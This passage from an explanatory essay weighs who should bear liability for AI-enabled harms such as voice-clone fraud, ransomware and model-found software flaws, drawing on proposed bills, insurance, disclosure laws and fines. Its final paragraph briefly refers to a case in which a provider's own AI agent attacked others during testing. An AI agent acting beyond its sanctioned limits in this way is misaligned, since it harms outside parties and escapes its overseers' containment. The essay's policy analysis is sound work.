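| CLAIM Act draft | Easier lawsuits against AI developers by third parties | AI developers |
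| Senate draft from September | A duty of care and federal power to block unsafe models | AI developers |

The Hawley–Murphy bill would put pressure on the company that runs an agent as well as the one that trained its model (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The CLAIM Act draft comes from Democratic representative Lori Trahan (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate draft would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), so it could remove some existing duties while adding a new one.

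None of these proposals would make a hospital install software updates. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI suggests spreading the duties more widely by asking governments to require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer AI services, and users to secure the systems they control. This resembles the least-cost rule, because whoever controls a system can often protect it at lower cost. The proposal also suits OpenAI, which would share the burden with its customers.

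### Insurance, disclosure laws and fines

Cyber insurers could encourage hardening by charging careful companies less. But *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a 2021 study by MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan for the British think tank RUSI, found that insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped. Many insurers later began to require precautions such as a second login check. A wholesaler that adds this check to get cover becomes harder to attack. Even so, a lower rate of claims among insured companies would not prove that insurance made them safer, because careful companies may be more likely to qualify.

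There is better evidence for laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. American states adopted these laws at different times, so Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) were able to compare the states in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* Using complaints to a federal agency from 2002 to 2009, they estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Some of this effect may come from victims who watched their accounts more closely after being warned, so the estimate does not show how much more companies spent on security.

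Fines can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes to outsiders. In 2025, Britain's data-protection regulator fined Advanced, a supplier of health-service software, £3.07 million over a 2022 ransomware attack that disrupted medical services. The attackers had used an account without a second login check. The fine was for poor protection of personal data and did not compensate patients for delayed care. One case is not enough to tell whether other suppliers improved their security, and there is little evidence that fines reduce breaches in general.

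Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the payments do. Publishing British banks' fraud figures had much less effect than making the banks pay, but a lawsuit can reveal things that a table of refund rates cannot, such as what managers knew and which precautions they rejected.

### Three test cases

In the cloned-voice transfer, the teacher's bank could probably prevent the fraud most cheaply. Suppose holding a suspicious payment overnight costs £5 in staff time and inconvenience, and holding a £6,000 scam payment stops the scam half the time. Each scam payment held then saves £3,000 on average, so holds are worthwhile if at least one in 600 held payments is such a scam. The cloning company could stop the scam earlier and more cheaply if most scammers depended on a few commercial cloning services and gave up when asked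 to prove consent. That is less likely because scammers can use free cloning software.

When ransomware exploits a flaw patched months ago, the organisation under attack is probably the cheapest preventer, because it only has to install a repair that already exists. Restricting the most capable models would achieve little, because criminals already exploit known weaknesses with cheap open models. The cost of installation could change the answer. If 10,000 customers each have to spend £200 checking and installing the patch, the total is £2 million. If the software maker could build safe automatic updates for £300,000, it would be the cheaper preventer.

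When a criminal uses a leading closed model to find a flaw nobody else knows about, the AI provider can probably prevent the attack at the lowest cost at first. The wholesaler can limit the damage with backups but has no patch to install. The software maker could use the same model to search for flaws but may not find them all before the criminal does. The provider can monitor accounts, restrict exploit-writing to verified users and give the software maker early access to the model.

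This answer would change once a downloadable model could find the same flaw. The provider's restrictions would then do little to stop the criminal, and the software maker could prevent the attack at the lowest cost because one repair protects all its customers who install it. If the attacker is the provider's own agent, as at Hugging Face, the provider can still prevent the attack at the lowest cost, whatever downloadable models can do, because only the provider can contain its own tests.
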